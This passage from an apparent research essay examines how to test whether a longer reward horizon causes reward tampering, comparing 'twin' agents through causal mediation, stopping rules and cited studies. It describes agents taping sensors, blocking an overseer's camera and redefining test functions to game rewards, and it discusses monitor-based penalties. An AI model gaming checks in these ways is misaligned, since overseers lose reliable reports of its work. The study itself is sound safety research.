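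The short twin is likely to learn more slowly if reward is rare and distant. Suppose the only reward is 1, for reaching a goal d steps away. Moving towards it now is worth gamma^d, while wasting a step first is worth gamma^(d+1). To learn that moving now is better, the agent has to detect the difference between these two values.

| Steps to the goal | Difference at gamma 0.9 | Difference at gamma 0.99 |
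|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.059 | 0.0095 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0082 |
| 50 | 0.00052 | 0.0061 |
| 100 | 0.0000027 | 0.0037 |

When the goal is five steps away, the difference is about six times larger for the agent with the shorter horizon. Beyond about 24 steps, it is larger for the agent with the longer horizon, and at 100 steps it is more than 1,000 times larger. At that distance, the shorter-horizon agent's difference is 0.0000027, which is easily lost among errors in the value estimates. Zhou and colleagues point out that when rewards are sparse, the relative advantage of any single action shrinks exponentially with distance to the goal.

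The difference disappears when gamma is 0, because any reward a step or more away counts for nothing. It also disappears when gamma is 1, because delay doesn't reduce a reward's value. Li and colleagues, who wanted their robots to finish as quickly as possible, therefore added a bonus for the time remaining when a robot completed its task.

More training won't always let the short twin catch up. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three ways in which shortening the horizon can make it impossible to identify the best policy from recorded data. When that happens, the short twin isn't just learning more slowly, and it would stay behind however long it trained.

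A related effect appears in language-model agents. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) varied how many turns an agent could take before training ended the episode with a reward of 0. Success rates rose with the limit up to a point, then levelled off. An agent with too low a limit can never earn reward on tasks that need more turns. A high limit lets it waste turns, and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which training with a large limit quickly collapsed. The turn limit changes the episode's length but not how the algorithm assigns credit, so the experiment is only an analogy for the twins.

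### Why the direction varies between tasks

A longer horizon improved results in some experiments and worsened them in others. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) trained agents on NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, rewarding them for revealing new parts of the map. They used PPO, the same algorithm as in Camera Dropbox, and trained five seeds per setting for 8 billion steps each. The return rose steadily as they increased gamma to 0.9995, an effective horizon of 2,000 steps. At higher values, performance collapsed, which they think was probably due to noisier return estimates.

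Li and colleagues also used PPO, but found that lower values of gamma gave better final results. They tried 0.99, 0.9975 and 1 on three tasks that require long-term reasoning. In the first, a simulated robot has to visit 15 zones as quickly as possible. The second adds a time limit for each zone, and in the third, the robot has to make six zones the same colour. The lower values improved the final undiscounted return on all three tasks and sped up learning on the first two.

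The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues did not test any value between 0.9975 and 1, so they could have missed a peak like the one in NetHack. They also designed their tasks to give frequent rewards, such as 1 for each new zone, so even an agent with a fairly short horizon could learn from them. The NetHack agents had billions of steps of data, which may have helped them cope with the noise of a longer horizon. But the tasks differ in many other ways, and neither experiment isolates why the results differ.

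The algorithm also matters. Li and colleagues modified PPO to predict the return's uncertainty as well as its average, and to update more cautiously where the uncertainty was high. With this change, agents trained with gamma at 1 matched or outperformed the ordinary discounted agents on all three tasks. The change didn't help at 0.99, so it seems to have removed a handicap specific to the long horizon. The ordinary agents at 0.99 still generally needed less experience to learn. An experimenter who stopped early could therefore have found the short-horizon agent ahead on a task where the long-horizon agent would end up better.

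A short twin can score poorly on total reward because it learns slowly, or because it has learned a different objective well. Li and colleagues compared the ordinary agent, with a gamma of 0.99, to one with a gamma of 1 and a hand-designed division of the task into zones. On the task with time limits, and to a lesser extent on the first task, the second agent earned a higher undiscounted return but a lower discounted one. The 0.99 agent was therefore better at what it had been trained to do, even though it was worse at the task as a whole.

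In NetHack, the effect of the horizon almost disappeared in a two-level agent built by Matthews and colleagues. Its controller chooses how much weight a lower-level policy should give to several rewards, such as those for eating food or getting better armour. Even with the controller's gamma close to 0.99, this agent outperformed ordinary PPO at 0.9995. Matthews and colleagues attribute its success to better exploration rather than longer-term reasoning, so a higher score in a long game doesn't by itself show that an agent gives more weight to distant rewards.

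An approval reward, like the one in MONA, can make the short twin learn faster. In Camera Dropbox, the MONA agent's detailed approval should in theory have given it a head start on the intended task that was unrelated to its horizon, because the ordinary agent had to learn the value of each move from its own noisy experience. Measuring this head start would require training agents with and without approval at the same short horizon and comparing how quickly they learned. The effect would depend on the overseer, because approval that failed to recognise useful preparation could slow the short twin down or stop it from learning the task.

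## What must be held equal before patience can be called the cause?

The twins need to be equally skilled and to have had the same amount of training. A difference in either could explain why the long-horizon twin tampers more. The horizon usually changes how fast a model learns, so experimenters can rarely make both equal just by choosing when to stop. If they stop both twins after the same number of steps, one tends to be more skilled, and training the other until it catches up gives it more steps.

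### How the horizon affects behaviour

The horizon setting can change the target behaviour along several paths:

- horizon → incentive → target behaviour
- horizon → learning speed → skill → target behaviour
- horizon → situations met in training → skill and target behaviour

The claim about patience covers only the effect patience has through the incentive. In the cleaning robot example, the incentive is the later reward for taping the sensor. Farquhar and colleagues define an incentive precisely with a causal influence diagram, a drawing of which parts of a decision problem affect which others. An agent has an incentive to control something if controlling it directly would let it earn more. They prove that an ordinary agent has this incentive for every later situation and reward in the episode. A MONA agent has it only for the current situation and for the reward and approval it receives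 there.

Farquhar and colleagues warn that removing the incentive to cheat may not stop a model from cheating if it acquired the tendency in some other way. The short- and long-horizon twins start from the same model, so both should have any tendency that was there before training.

The horizon can affect tampering by changing the robot's skill, which has nothing to do with waiting for reward. Taping a sensor takes some competence, so a robot that handles objects well may succeed at it more often, whatever its horizon. Skill could also reduce tampering, if a good cleaner earns so much reward by cleaning that it would gain little from taping the sensor. Either way, if the horizon changes how fast the robot learns, it also changes how often the robot tampers at a given point in training.

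Task reward comes last on these paths. Both skill and the target behaviour raise it, the latter because a taped sensor keeps reading "clean". In the test-driven development experiment, the long twin earned more reward in training but wrote worse code. Twins with the same task reward can therefore have earned it in different ways.

### Total and direct effects

The total effect of the horizon is the whole difference it makes to behaviour. A direct effect leaves out the part that passes through an intermediate variable, which here is skill. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, illustrates the difference with a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, and pregnancy makes clots more likely, so the pill could have little total effect on clots even if it causes them directly.

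The same thing can happen with twins. When training stopped at 1,000 updates, each cleaning robot taped its sensors in 5 per cent of episodes. The long horizon may have made tampering more attractive but also slowed the robot's learning, so that the two effects cancelled.

Pearl defines two kinds of direct effect. Applied to the twins, his definitions become:

total effect = rate with long horizon − rate with short horizon

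controlled direct effect = rate with long horizon at skill z − rate with short horizon at skill z

natural direct effect = rate with long horizon at the skill the short twin reached − rate with short horizon

The controlled effect holds skill at a level z chosen by the experimenter, while the natural effect holds it at whatever level the short twin reaches. The choice matters when the horizon has more influence at some skill levels than at others. In Pearl's example, a drug works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient takes aspirin only when treated with the drug. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because aspirin is held at the untreated level, which is none. Its controlled direct effect is not zero when aspirin is held at a level high enough for the drug to work.

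The direct effect of a long horizon on tampering could depend on skill. Suppose that a long horizon leads to tampering only in robots skilled enough to handle tape. An experimenter would then find no direct effect when comparing the twins at low skill, but a large one at high skill. The experimenter therefore can't infer much about other skill levels from a result at one.

Patience can be called the cause of tampering only if the horizon has a direct effect when skill is held fixed. A developer choosing a horizon for a product, with a fixed training budget, may care more about the total effect. They want to know how often the finished model will tamper, whether the extra tampering comes from patience or from faster learning.

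Pearl credits Robins and Greenland (1992) with pointing out that measuring the natural direct effect would require testing the same people with and without the treatment. This is rarely possible, because a treated patient is no longer an untreated one. But an experimenter can train the same starting model once with each horizon and compare how skilled it becomes. Chance events still differ between runs, so each horizon needs several.

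It is still difficult to give the long twin the short twin's level of skill without changing anything else. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) makes the general point that a natural direct effect has a practical meaning only if it is clear how someone would carry out the intervention. We could match the twins' skill by stopping the long twin early if it learns faster, or training it for longer if it learns more slowly, but either would also change the number of updates it receives.

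The situations each twin meets in training are a further problem, because they can affect skill and tampering separately. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) reports a proof that, in most settings, data can't separate natural direct and indirect effects when the treatment changes something that influences both the intermediate variable and the outcome.

The claim that patience is the cause at a given skill level requires a direct effect with skill held fixed at that level. That effect isn't enough to establish the claim, because it includes every path that bypasses skill, and the incentive is only one of these.

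### How matching can create a false difference

The horizon affects both skill and task reward. Comparing only twins with the same skill or reward therefore conditions on something the treatment has changed, which statisticians call post-treatment conditioning. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) show in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that this can bias an estimate in either direction and by any amount.

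They demonstrate it with an experiment on 1,234 people recruited online, who read a short biography of a judge on Colorado's supreme court. For a randomly chosen group, the biography added that Donald Trump had named her as a possible pick for the US Supreme Court. Participants then rated on a four-point scale how likely they would be to keep her in office. The added sentence lowered her average rating by 0.21 points.

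Montgomery and colleagues then split the participants by how close they felt to the judge politically, which the study had measured after the biography. The sentence appeared to raise her rating by 0.26 among people who placed her within one point of themselves on a seven-point scale, and to lower it by 0.46 among everyone else.

The sentence had made the judge seem more conservative, which changed who felt close to her. People who felt close to her were more conservative in the group that read the sentence, averaging 4.6 on the seven-point scale compared with 3.7 in the other group. The apparent rise came from comparing different kinds of people.

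In a simplified case, they show that the error has a simple form:

apparent effect = true effect + (influence of a hidden factor) × (difference in that factor between the matched groups)

Random assignment makes the difference in the hidden factor zero on average. Matching on a consequence of the treatment can bring it back.

Here is an invented version with twins. Suppose that half the runs at each horizon happen to explore widely and half explore narrowly. Wide explorers learn faster and also stumble on the tape more often, so they tamper in 30 per cent of episodes and narrow explorers in 10 per cent. The horizon has no effect on tampering, but the long twin learns faster. After 400 steps, the results are:

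| Run | Skill | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Long horizon, wide explorer | 0.85 | 30% |
| Long horizon, narrow explorer | 0.65 | 10% |
| Short horizon, wide explorer | 0.65 | 30% |
| Short horizon, narrow explorer | 0.45 | 10% |

The average tampering rate over all runs is 20 per cent for both horizons, which correctly shows that the horizon has no effect. But an experimenter who compares only runs with a skill of 0.65 is comparing the long horizon's narrow explorers with the short horizon's wide explorers. The long horizon then seems to reduce tampering by 20 percentage points.

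Stopping each run when it reaches a skill of 0.65 would avoid this error, because every run would stay in the comparison. The runs would then differ in their number of updates, though in this example that doesn't affect tampering. The error returns if the experimenter drops runs that never reach the target.

Coppock (2019) describes a similar problem in a study in which researchers emailed election officials questions about voting. Officials answered 70.5 per cent of emails from senders with non-Latino white names and 64.8 per cent of those from senders with Latino names. The researchers also compared how friendly the replies were. But the sender's name had affected who replied, so the officials who answered one group may have differed from those who answered the other.

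These mistakes are common even among careful experimenters. Montgomery and colleagues checked 75 experimental articles from three leading political science journals and found post-treatment conditioning in 35 of them. They also warn against treating a non-significant difference between groups as proof that the groups are equal. With five or ten runs per horizon, twins could differ noticeably in skill without a test detecting it.

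Adjusting for a consequence of the treatment is sometimes reasonable. Rosenbaum (1984), in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable*, says that it may be advisable in studies without random assignment if the variable stands in for a missing earlier one. For example, second-year high school test scores might stand in for missing scores from before high school. It may also be advisable if the groups differ greatly on something that the treatment was not expected to change much. Neither reason fits twins well. They start as the same model, so they have no earlier difference in skill to correct, and there are good reasons to expect the horizon to change skill.

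Experimenters can't avoid this problem by declining to match agents on skill, because the claim they are testing is about the effect of patience at equal skill. Montgomery and colleagues argue that separating a direct effect from one that runs through an intermediate variable always requires something more, usually the assumption that no hidden factor affects both that variable and the outcome. For twin agents trained with different horizons, this means assuming that whatever makes some runs more skilled does not also make them tamper more or less by another route.

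### Three meanings of optimisation strength

The rival explanation is that stronger optimisation, rather than patience, causes the difference. Twin agents matched on one measure of optimisation (updates, skill or distance from the starting model) can still differ on the others.

Updates are easy to count, but the digit-labelling task showed that they can differ in accuracy and in how much experience each one uses. Skill is closer to what most people mean by progress. Measuring it requires a test that the target behaviour can't influence, such as checking the floor with a second sensor that the robot can't reach. Without such a test, the target behaviour can influence the measure of skill, just as it can influence task reward.

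Distance from the starting model is how much training has changed the model's choices. Researchers often measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of the same actions before and after training. If an action has probability p after training and q before, the divergence is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible actions.

The target behaviour contributes to this distance. Treat taping the sensor as a single yes-or-no choice that the starting model makes 5 per cent of the time. If the long twin makes it 40 per cent of the time, that choice alone adds

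0.4 × log(0.4/0.05) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.95) ≈ 0.56

to its divergence in situations where the choice comes up. A short twin that still tapes its sensor 5 per cent of the time adds nothing. To be equally far from the starting model, the short twin would have to change more in other ways, perhaps by becoming a better cleaner. Matching on distance could therefore leave the twins unequal in skill.

#### Measuring optimisation pressure

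In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) measure optimisation differently, by how strictly a policy favours high-return actions. They study what happens when an agent optimises a proxy reward that differs from the true one. Goodhart's law predicts that the true reward will rise at first and then fall as the agent optimises the proxy further.

A regularisation strength, alpha, controls the process by keeping the policy partly random. Optimisation pressure is e^(−alpha), so it is close to 0 for a nearly random policy and close to 1 for a nearly optimal one. Alpha is applied in two ways. One adds to the reward a bonus of alpha times the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. The other, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of each action proportional to e^(Q/alpha), where Q is the best return available after taking that action.

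Suppose an agent has two actions, with returns of 1 and 0. Lowering alpha from 1 to 0.5 raises the pressure from 0.37 to 0.61, and a Boltzmann-rational agent then picks the better action 88 per cent of the time instead of 73 per cent. This scale describes the finished policy, regardless of how many updates produced it.

Karwowski and colleagues varied the environment, the rewards and gamma, and recorded 30,400 results. In 19.3 per cent of them, the true reward fell from an earlier peak. They explain the drop geometrically. At first, a change that raises the proxy reward usually raises the true reward too, if the two are similar. Eventually the policy reaches a limit, such as an action whose probability can't go below zero, and can only raise the proxy further by moving in a different direction. Each new direction brings a new risk of lowering the true reward, so a drop becomes more likely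 as optimisation pressure increases. This can happen without a long horizon, which makes the rival explanation more plausible.

They also tested the effect of gamma separately, in randomly generated environments where they held the distribution of other settings fixed. Agents with a lower gamma lost slightly less true reward. On a scale from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best, the fitted average loss was 0.003 at a gamma of 0 and 0.010 at a gamma of 1. The correlation was 0.07, so gamma accounted for at most about 1 per cent of the variation.

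This small effect is only weak evidence against the patience claim. The environments and rewards were random, so few of them may have offered anything like sensor tampering, where an agent gives up reward now to get more later. Karwowski and colleagues also discounted the true reward with the same gamma as the proxy, so their standard changed with gamma, whereas an experimenter comparing twins would judge both twins by the same standard.

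An equal alpha also doesn't guarantee equal pressure on the twins. A longer horizon adds up more rewards, which can widen the gap in return between a good action and a bad one. The same alpha would then leave the long-horizon twin's policy less random. Putting returns on a common scale, as Karwowski and colleagues do, reduces this problem but may not remove it for every choice.

### Three invented worlds

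The following numbers are invented to show how the choice of stopping rule can produce a wrong answer. A twin's skill after t training steps is

s = 1 − exp(−t/tau)

Skill starts at 0 and approaches 1. Each training step is one update, and tau is the number of steps a twin needs to reach a skill of 0.63, so a smaller tau means faster learning. The rate of the target behaviour is b. In each world, an experimenter compares the twins after 400 steps and again when each first reaches a task reward of 0.75.

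In World A, behaviour depends only on skill, with b = s², and the task reward equals skill. The long twin learns faster, with a tau of 200 against 400 for the short twin. After 400 steps, their skills are 0.86 and 0.63, so their rates of the target behaviour are 0.75 and 0.40. The horizon has a total effect of 0.35, but all of it passes through skill, so it would be a mistake to call it patience. At a reward of 0.75, the twins are equally skilled and both have a rate of 0.56.

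In World B, the long twin has learned a delayed-payoff strategy and the short twin has not. Both have a tau of 200. The long twin's rate equals its skill, the short twin's rate is always 0, and the target behaviour earns extra reward:

task reward = s + 0.5b

After 400 steps, both twins have a skill of 0.86, and their rates are 0.86 and 0. This comparison correctly points to patience.

Matching on reward understates the effect in World B. The long twin reaches a reward of 0.75 after 139 steps, when its skill is 0.50 and the target behaviour supplies the other 0.25. The short twin's reward comes entirely from skill, so it reaches 0.75 after 277 steps, when its skill is also 0.75. At these points their rates of the target behaviour are 0.50 and 0, whereas two twins with a skill of 0.75 would have rates of 0.75 and 0. The short twin's reward never reaches 1, so the twins can't be matched on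 reward once the long twin's reward reaches 1, after about 220 steps.

In World C, the target behaviour depends on the number of updates, with b = t/2000. This might happen if each update slightly weakened the starting model's tendency to avoid tampering, whether or not it improved the model's cleaning. The task reward equals skill again, but now the long twin learns more slowly, with a tau of 400 against 200. After 400 steps, both twins show the target behaviour at a rate of 0.20. To reach a reward of 0.75, the long twin needs 555 steps, which gives it a rate of 0.28, while the short twin needs 277 steps and has a rate of 0.14. The long twin's extra training causes this gap, which could be mistaken for an effect of patience. A perfect measure of skill wouldn't remove the gap, because the twins already have equal skill at that reward.

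| World | What causes the behaviour | Long and short twin after 400 steps | Long and short twin at a reward of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Skill | 0.75 and 0.40: false sign of patience | 0.56 and 0.56: correct |
| B | Patience | 0.86 and 0: correct | 0.50 and 0: right direction, but understated |
| C | Number of updates | 0.20 and 0.20: correct | 0.28 and 0.14: false sign of patience |

The long twin has the higher rate in both comparisons only in World B. This result isn't specific to the chosen numbers. Suppose that the target behaviour depends only on skill and updates, and rises with both. A long twin that always learns faster will have the higher rate after equal steps, but not at equal reward, because it reaches any given reward with fewer updates. If it always learns more slowly, the reverse holds. It can therefore have the higher rate in both comparisons only if there is some other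 cause.

That argument fails if the learning curves cross, with the short twin learning faster at first and the long twin overtaking it later. The long twin will have had more updates when the two are matched at a low reward, and will have more skill when they are matched at a late step. These differences could make it show more of the target behaviour in both comparisons, even if patience had no effect.

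In Worlds A and C, no choice of stopping points after training begins gives the twins both equal skill and an equal number of updates. To match them on both, the experimenter would need a way to change how fast a twin learns without changing its horizon.

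## What goes wrong when both twins stop after equal steps?

A twin that has learned very little can look safe because it lacks the skill for the target behaviour. If one twin learns more slowly, stopping both after the same number of steps can hide an effect of patience or suggest one that doesn't exist. The comparison can also be unequal because "steps" has several meanings and the same settings may suit one twin better than the other.

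### What counts as the same amount of training

Experimenters can measure training in gradient updates (how many times the algorithm changes the model), environment interactions (how many actions the agent takes), generated tokens or arithmetic operations. When one twin's episodes are shorter, the twins can match on one of these measures and differ greatly on another.

Suppose that a language model controls the cleaning robot and that each update uses 64 episodes. The short twin's episodes last 10 steps and the long twin's last 50. The short twin writes 100 tokens at each step, while the long twin has learned to write longer plans of 150 tokens. Before each step, both reread everything they have written so far in the episode. The number of arithmetic operations is roughly proportional to the number of tokens read and written. After 1,000 updates, the totals are:

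| Measure | Short twin | Long twin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Interactions | 640,000 | 3.2 million | 5 |
| Tokens written | 64 million | 480 million | 7.5 |
| Tokens read and written | 352 million | 12.2 billion | 35 |

The experimenter would have to stop the long twin after 200 updates to match the short twin's number of interactions, or after about 29 updates to match its number of operations.

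Lowering gamma instead of shortening the episodes removes the most obvious cause of this mismatch. But episodes can still differ in length because the twins behave differently. In Camera Dropbox, for example, an agent that blocks the camera can play for longer. Collecting a fixed number of interactions for each update, rather than a fixed number of episodes, keeps both interactions and updates equal between the twins, but it does not equalise tokens or operations.

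Hilton and colleagues give a formula for the total cost of training that includes the cost of running the environment:

total cost ∝ (N + Nₑ) × E

N is the number of parameters in the model and E is the number of interactions. Nₑ is the compute needed to run the environment for one step, expressed as the size of a model that would take the same compute to run. Twins have the same N and normally the same Nₑ, so by this formula they use the same compute if they have the same number of interactions. The formula assumes that every interaction takes the same compute, which is not true in the example above because later steps require more rereading.

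The best measure depends on the question. An experimenter who suspects that updates themselves reduce a model's reluctance to tamper should match the number of updates. A developer with a fixed budget would care more about operations or money.

### The dispute over large batches

In the late 2010s, machine learning researchers disagreed about whether training with large batches produced worse neural networks. A batch is the set of examples the algorithm averages over to make one update, and an epoch is one pass through the training data. Larger batches mean fewer updates per epoch, so two networks trained with different batch sizes can't have both equal updates and equal epochs.

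In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six classification networks with batches of 256 examples and with batches of 10 per cent of the training data, running each version five times. The large-batch version of every network did worse on test data, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points. Keskar and colleagues attributed this to "sharp minima", solutions in which a small change to the network's parameters greatly increases its error.

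Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) argued in *Train longer, generalize better* that the real cause was too few updates. In one test, they trained the network Resnet44 to classify small images, using batches of either 128 or 4,096. Over the same number of epochs, the large-batch version made 1/32 as many updates.

| Resnet44 training | Accuracy on validation images |
|---|---|
| Small batch | 92.83% |
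| Large batch, equal epochs | 86.10% |
| Large batch, equal epochs, adjusted settings | 90.50% |
| Large batch, equal updates, adjusted settings | 93.07% |

The adjusted settings were a higher learning rate and a change to batch normalisation, a technique that rescales signals inside the network using averages over the batch. These closed more than half the gap, and equalising the number of updates closed the rest. With equal updates, the large-batch version beat the small-batch version on five of the six networks compared and fell 0.13 points short on the other.

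But with equal updates, the large-batch network processed 32 times as many examples, so this comparison favoured large batches just as equal epochs had favoured small ones. Shallue, Lee and colleagues made both comparisons in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2018), as part of a larger project that trained 168,160 models. On two small image datasets and a collection of news text, they looked for the best result at each batch size within a given budget. Larger batches did better with equal updates, and smaller ones with equal epochs.

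On the two image datasets, training could run until performance almost stopped improving, and batch size then made little or no difference. Reaching that point took millions of updates with small batches and thousands of epochs with large ones, even though the tasks were simple.

Shallue and colleagues concluded that differences in training budgets and tuning explained much of the disagreement. Keskar and colleagues trained every network until its training loss stopped improving, so equal epochs can't explain their result. Shallue and colleagues point instead to the learning rate, which was the same for both batch sizes, and to how batch normalisation worked with large batches. Not everyone accepted that more training would close the gap. *A New Perspective for Understanding Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites earlier observations that it persists even with an unlimited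 training budget.

Experimenters would face the same choice with twins if they gave the long twin larger batches to offset its noisier updates.

### What the equal-steps rule does well

Experimenters can choose the stopping point before they see any results, so it doesn't depend on skill, reward or tampering. This avoids the bias of matching twins on something the horizon has changed. Every run stays in the comparison, including those that learn almost nothing.

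With enough runs at each horizon, the difference in tampering after 1,000 updates is an unbiased estimate of the horizon's total effect at that point. But it doesn't show whether skill or patience caused the difference. In the invented World A, the cause was skill. The estimate also applies only to 1,000 updates and could be different after 3,000.

### When an undertrained twin looks safe

A small experiment by Heath shows that an absence of cheating after short training can mean little. In Camera Dropbox, Heath replaced the exactly calculated approval with approval learned from examples. One simple classifier estimated the probability of the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability of cheating, and the reward was the difference between the two estimates.

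Heath trained these agents for 768, 1,536 or 3,072 steps, with horizons of one or four moves. The original experiment used about a million steps. None of the agents trained with learned approval cheated as heavily as the original ordinary agent. The best run had a one-move horizon and 1,536 steps of training. It never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9 per cent of episodes, whereas the original MONA agent almost always did. In most of the remaining episodes it presumably failed to deliver a box at all.

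Heath interprets this as a sign of too little optimisation and notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Longer training might have made the agents more capable or led them to cheat. Heath also suggests that the classifiers' signal may have been too weak to teach any coherent policy. Most configurations had only one run, and results could vary between runs even with the same random seed, so the 11.9 per cent figure is uncertain.

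1,536 steps is only about 31 full-length episodes, and the original ordinary agent had about 650 times as much training. Training an ordinary agent for 1,536 steps too would be a useful check. If it also never cheated, the absence of cheating in the other agents would be no evidence of an effect of their horizon or approval.

Test-driven development could have given the same false reassurance, because the long twin began to cheat openly only after about 500 steps.

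Undertraining also affected the digit-labelling experiment, in which Hilton and colleagues measured how the best model size grows with the amount of computation. They gave every horizon the same number of interactions, and the results suggested that the best size grows more slowly at longer horizons. But the larger models at those horizons had not trained long enough for their size to help, so Hilton and colleagues think they probably underestimated the growth there.

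Undertraining can hide an effect of patience if the long-horizon twin learns more slowly, or exaggerate one if the short-horizon twin does. Reporting each twin's skill next to its tampering rate makes undertraining visible. When both twins score close to zero on the intended task, their tampering rates are very weak evidence about patience.

### Training for longer

An obvious remedy is to keep training and see whether the result changes. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) did this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, though they compared easier and harder training problems rather than short and long horizons. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on programming problems where it could cheat by redefining the function that ran the tests.

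Wong and colleagues ran every condition with ten random seeds. Each run lasted 400 steps, and each step used 16 answers to each of 16 problems. They counted a run as hacking if answers that exploited the loophole came to outnumber correct ones. Before training, the model solved 20 per cent of the hard set and 49 per cent of the easy set. When no monitor penalised cheating, all ten runs on the hard set and six of the ten on the easy set ended up hacking. Hacking began about 70 steps later on average with the easy problems.

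Given that delay, the other four runs might have started hacking soon after step 400. Wong and colleagues therefore extended the training on easy problems to 800 steps. They found nearly the same hacking and performance on the test problems as at 400 steps, with no statistically significant differences, and concluded that the easier problems changed what the model learned and did not merely delay the hacking. Because of the cost, they did not extend the other runs. This matters little for the unmonitored hard set, where every run was already hacking.

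The plateau makes a delay of a few dozen steps an unlikely explanation, but the four clean runs might still have started hacking with more training. Even if each had a 50 per cent chance of starting during the extra 400 steps, all four would stay clean about 6 per cent of the time. The original difference could also be due to chance. If problem difficulty had no effect, a split at least as uneven as six out of ten against ten out of ten would still occur about 9 per cent of the time. Chance is less likely, though, because the other conditions, in which monitors penalised cheating, showed the same pattern.

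A model can also stop changing because it has stopped exploring. Once it reliably solves a problem, it may almost never redefine the tests, so training has no successful cheating to reinforce. The incentive would still exist, and a different random seed or a harder problem could lead to tampering. A plateau in tampering is therefore weak evidence that a short horizon has removed the incentive.

If experimenters extend training, they should decide by how much in advance and extend both twins equally. Extending only the twin that looks safe would break the equality in steps that makes the rule useful. Experimenters should also check that skill has levelled off, because a twin that is still improving at the task may still learn to tamper.

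### Settings that suit one twin better

Hilton and colleagues found that the learning rate was by far the most important setting to tune, and that its best value could vary substantially with model size and training length. If an experimenter tunes it on the short twin and reuses that value for the long twin, the long twin may learn slowly because the value doesn't suit it.

Research on batch size had this problem. Several studies tuned the learning rate for one batch size and used a rule of thumb for the others, such as doubling the rate whenever the batch size doubled. Shallue and colleagues argue that this systematically favors the batch size used for tuning and sizes close to it. They found no rule that worked reliably across all their tasks.

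They instead tuned each batch size separately, usually with 100 trials, and repeated the search if the best setting lay near the edge of the range. This was still not perfectly fair, because they chose the ranges by hand and gave batch sizes that missed the target in the first search another chance with a revised range.

Experimenters could tune each twin separately, using the same method and number of trials. They should choose the settings that give the best skill, because choosing by task reward could favour settings that help the long twin cheat. But if the chosen settings differ, the twins no longer differ only in horizon, and a higher learning rate might itself lead to more tampering. Experimenters could check whether separate tuning changes the result by comparing the twins once with shared settings and once with separately tuned ones. With large language models, 100 trials per twin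 would be very expensive.

### Checkpoints from partway through a run

Training often starts with a high learning rate and lowers it gradually, so that later updates are smaller. A common way to do this is a cosine schedule:

learning rate at step t = low + ½ × (high − low) × (1 + cos(πt/T))

The rate falls from "high" at the start of training to "low" at step T, the planned end. If high is 1 and low is 0.1, the rate at step 400 is still 0.69 in a run planned for 1,000 steps, but has already fallen to 0.1 in a run planned for 400. Both models have had 400 updates, but the model from the longer run has not yet had the small updates that usually improve a model at the end of training.

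*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced the Chinchilla language model, found that models performed worse when the learning-rate schedule was much longer than the training run. According to *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024), a checkpoint taken partway through a cosine schedule underestimates how well a model can perform after the same number of steps.

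Measurements from unfinished training have misled researchers before. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a 2020 study used results from early in training to work out how best to divide computation between a larger model and more data, which biased its conclusions towards large models trained for too few steps. Hilton and colleagues report that the best model size grows with computation to the power of about 0.73 in the earlier work, compared with about 0.50 in the Chinchilla paper. With ten times as much computation, the best model would be about 5.4 times larger by the earlier estimate and about 3.2 times larger by the later one.

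If experimenters compare the twins at step 400 of a 1,000-step run, both have the same high learning rate, but it may not affect them equally. If the long twin's updates are noisier, large updates would probably hurt it more, and it could look less skilled than it would after a run planned to end at step 400.

The safest solution is a separate run for each budget. Hilton and colleagues did not do this because of the compute required and the difficulty of tuning so many schedules. They used a single schedule that seemed to work well for several budgets, so they treat their exact estimates as uncertain. An option that takes less compute is to keep the learning rate constant in the main run, then copy each checkpoint of interest and train the copy briefly while lowering the rate.

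The learning rate schedule also affects what we can learn from extending a run. If the rate has fallen almost to zero by step 400, another 400 steps at that rate will barely change the model, so we would expect a plateau whether or not the model was about to start tampering. Raising the rate again would make the extension more informative but could disturb what the model has learned. Either way, experimenters should measure tampering before and after the learning rate falls, because the Chinchilla findings concern how well models predict text, and tampering may respond differently.

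## What goes wrong when both twins stop at equal task reward?

Twins stopped at equal task reward can still differ in skill, which is the difference this stopping rule is meant to remove. A twin that gets part of its reward by cheating can score as well as a more skilled twin that works honestly. There may also be no high reward level that both twins reach, and the slower twin gets more updates. If one twin reached the target by luck, the two may not really be matched even on reward.

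### Which reward to match

An experimenter could match the twins on their own training objectives, on total task reward without discounting, or on a separate test of skill.

Training objectives are a poor choice because different discount factors put reward on different scales. Suppose the cleaning robot can earn 1 point at each of 50 steps. If it earns every point, its return is 50 without discounting, 9.9 with gamma at 0.9, and 1 with gamma at 0. Dividing each return by its maximum doesn't solve the problem, because the same behaviour can still get different scores. A robot that spends four steps taping its sensor and then earns a point at each of the other 46 gets 0.92 of the maximum without discounting, 0.65 with gamma at 0.9, and 0 with gamma at 0.

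Total task reward is on the same scale for both twins, but it favours the long twin, whose training objective is closer to that total. It also includes any reward the twins earn by cheating, as it did in test-driven development.

A held-out test of skill comes closest to the purpose of the rule, though not every held-out test measures skill. For Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues also calculated an "ideal reward", which the agent never saw. It gives 1 for the first box and takes away 1 for each further box. Leaving out the small charge for each move, the scores are:

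| What the agent does | Reward in training | Ideal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers no box | 0 | 0 |
| Delivers one box | 1 | 1 |
| Blocks the camera and delivers both boxes | 2 | 0 |

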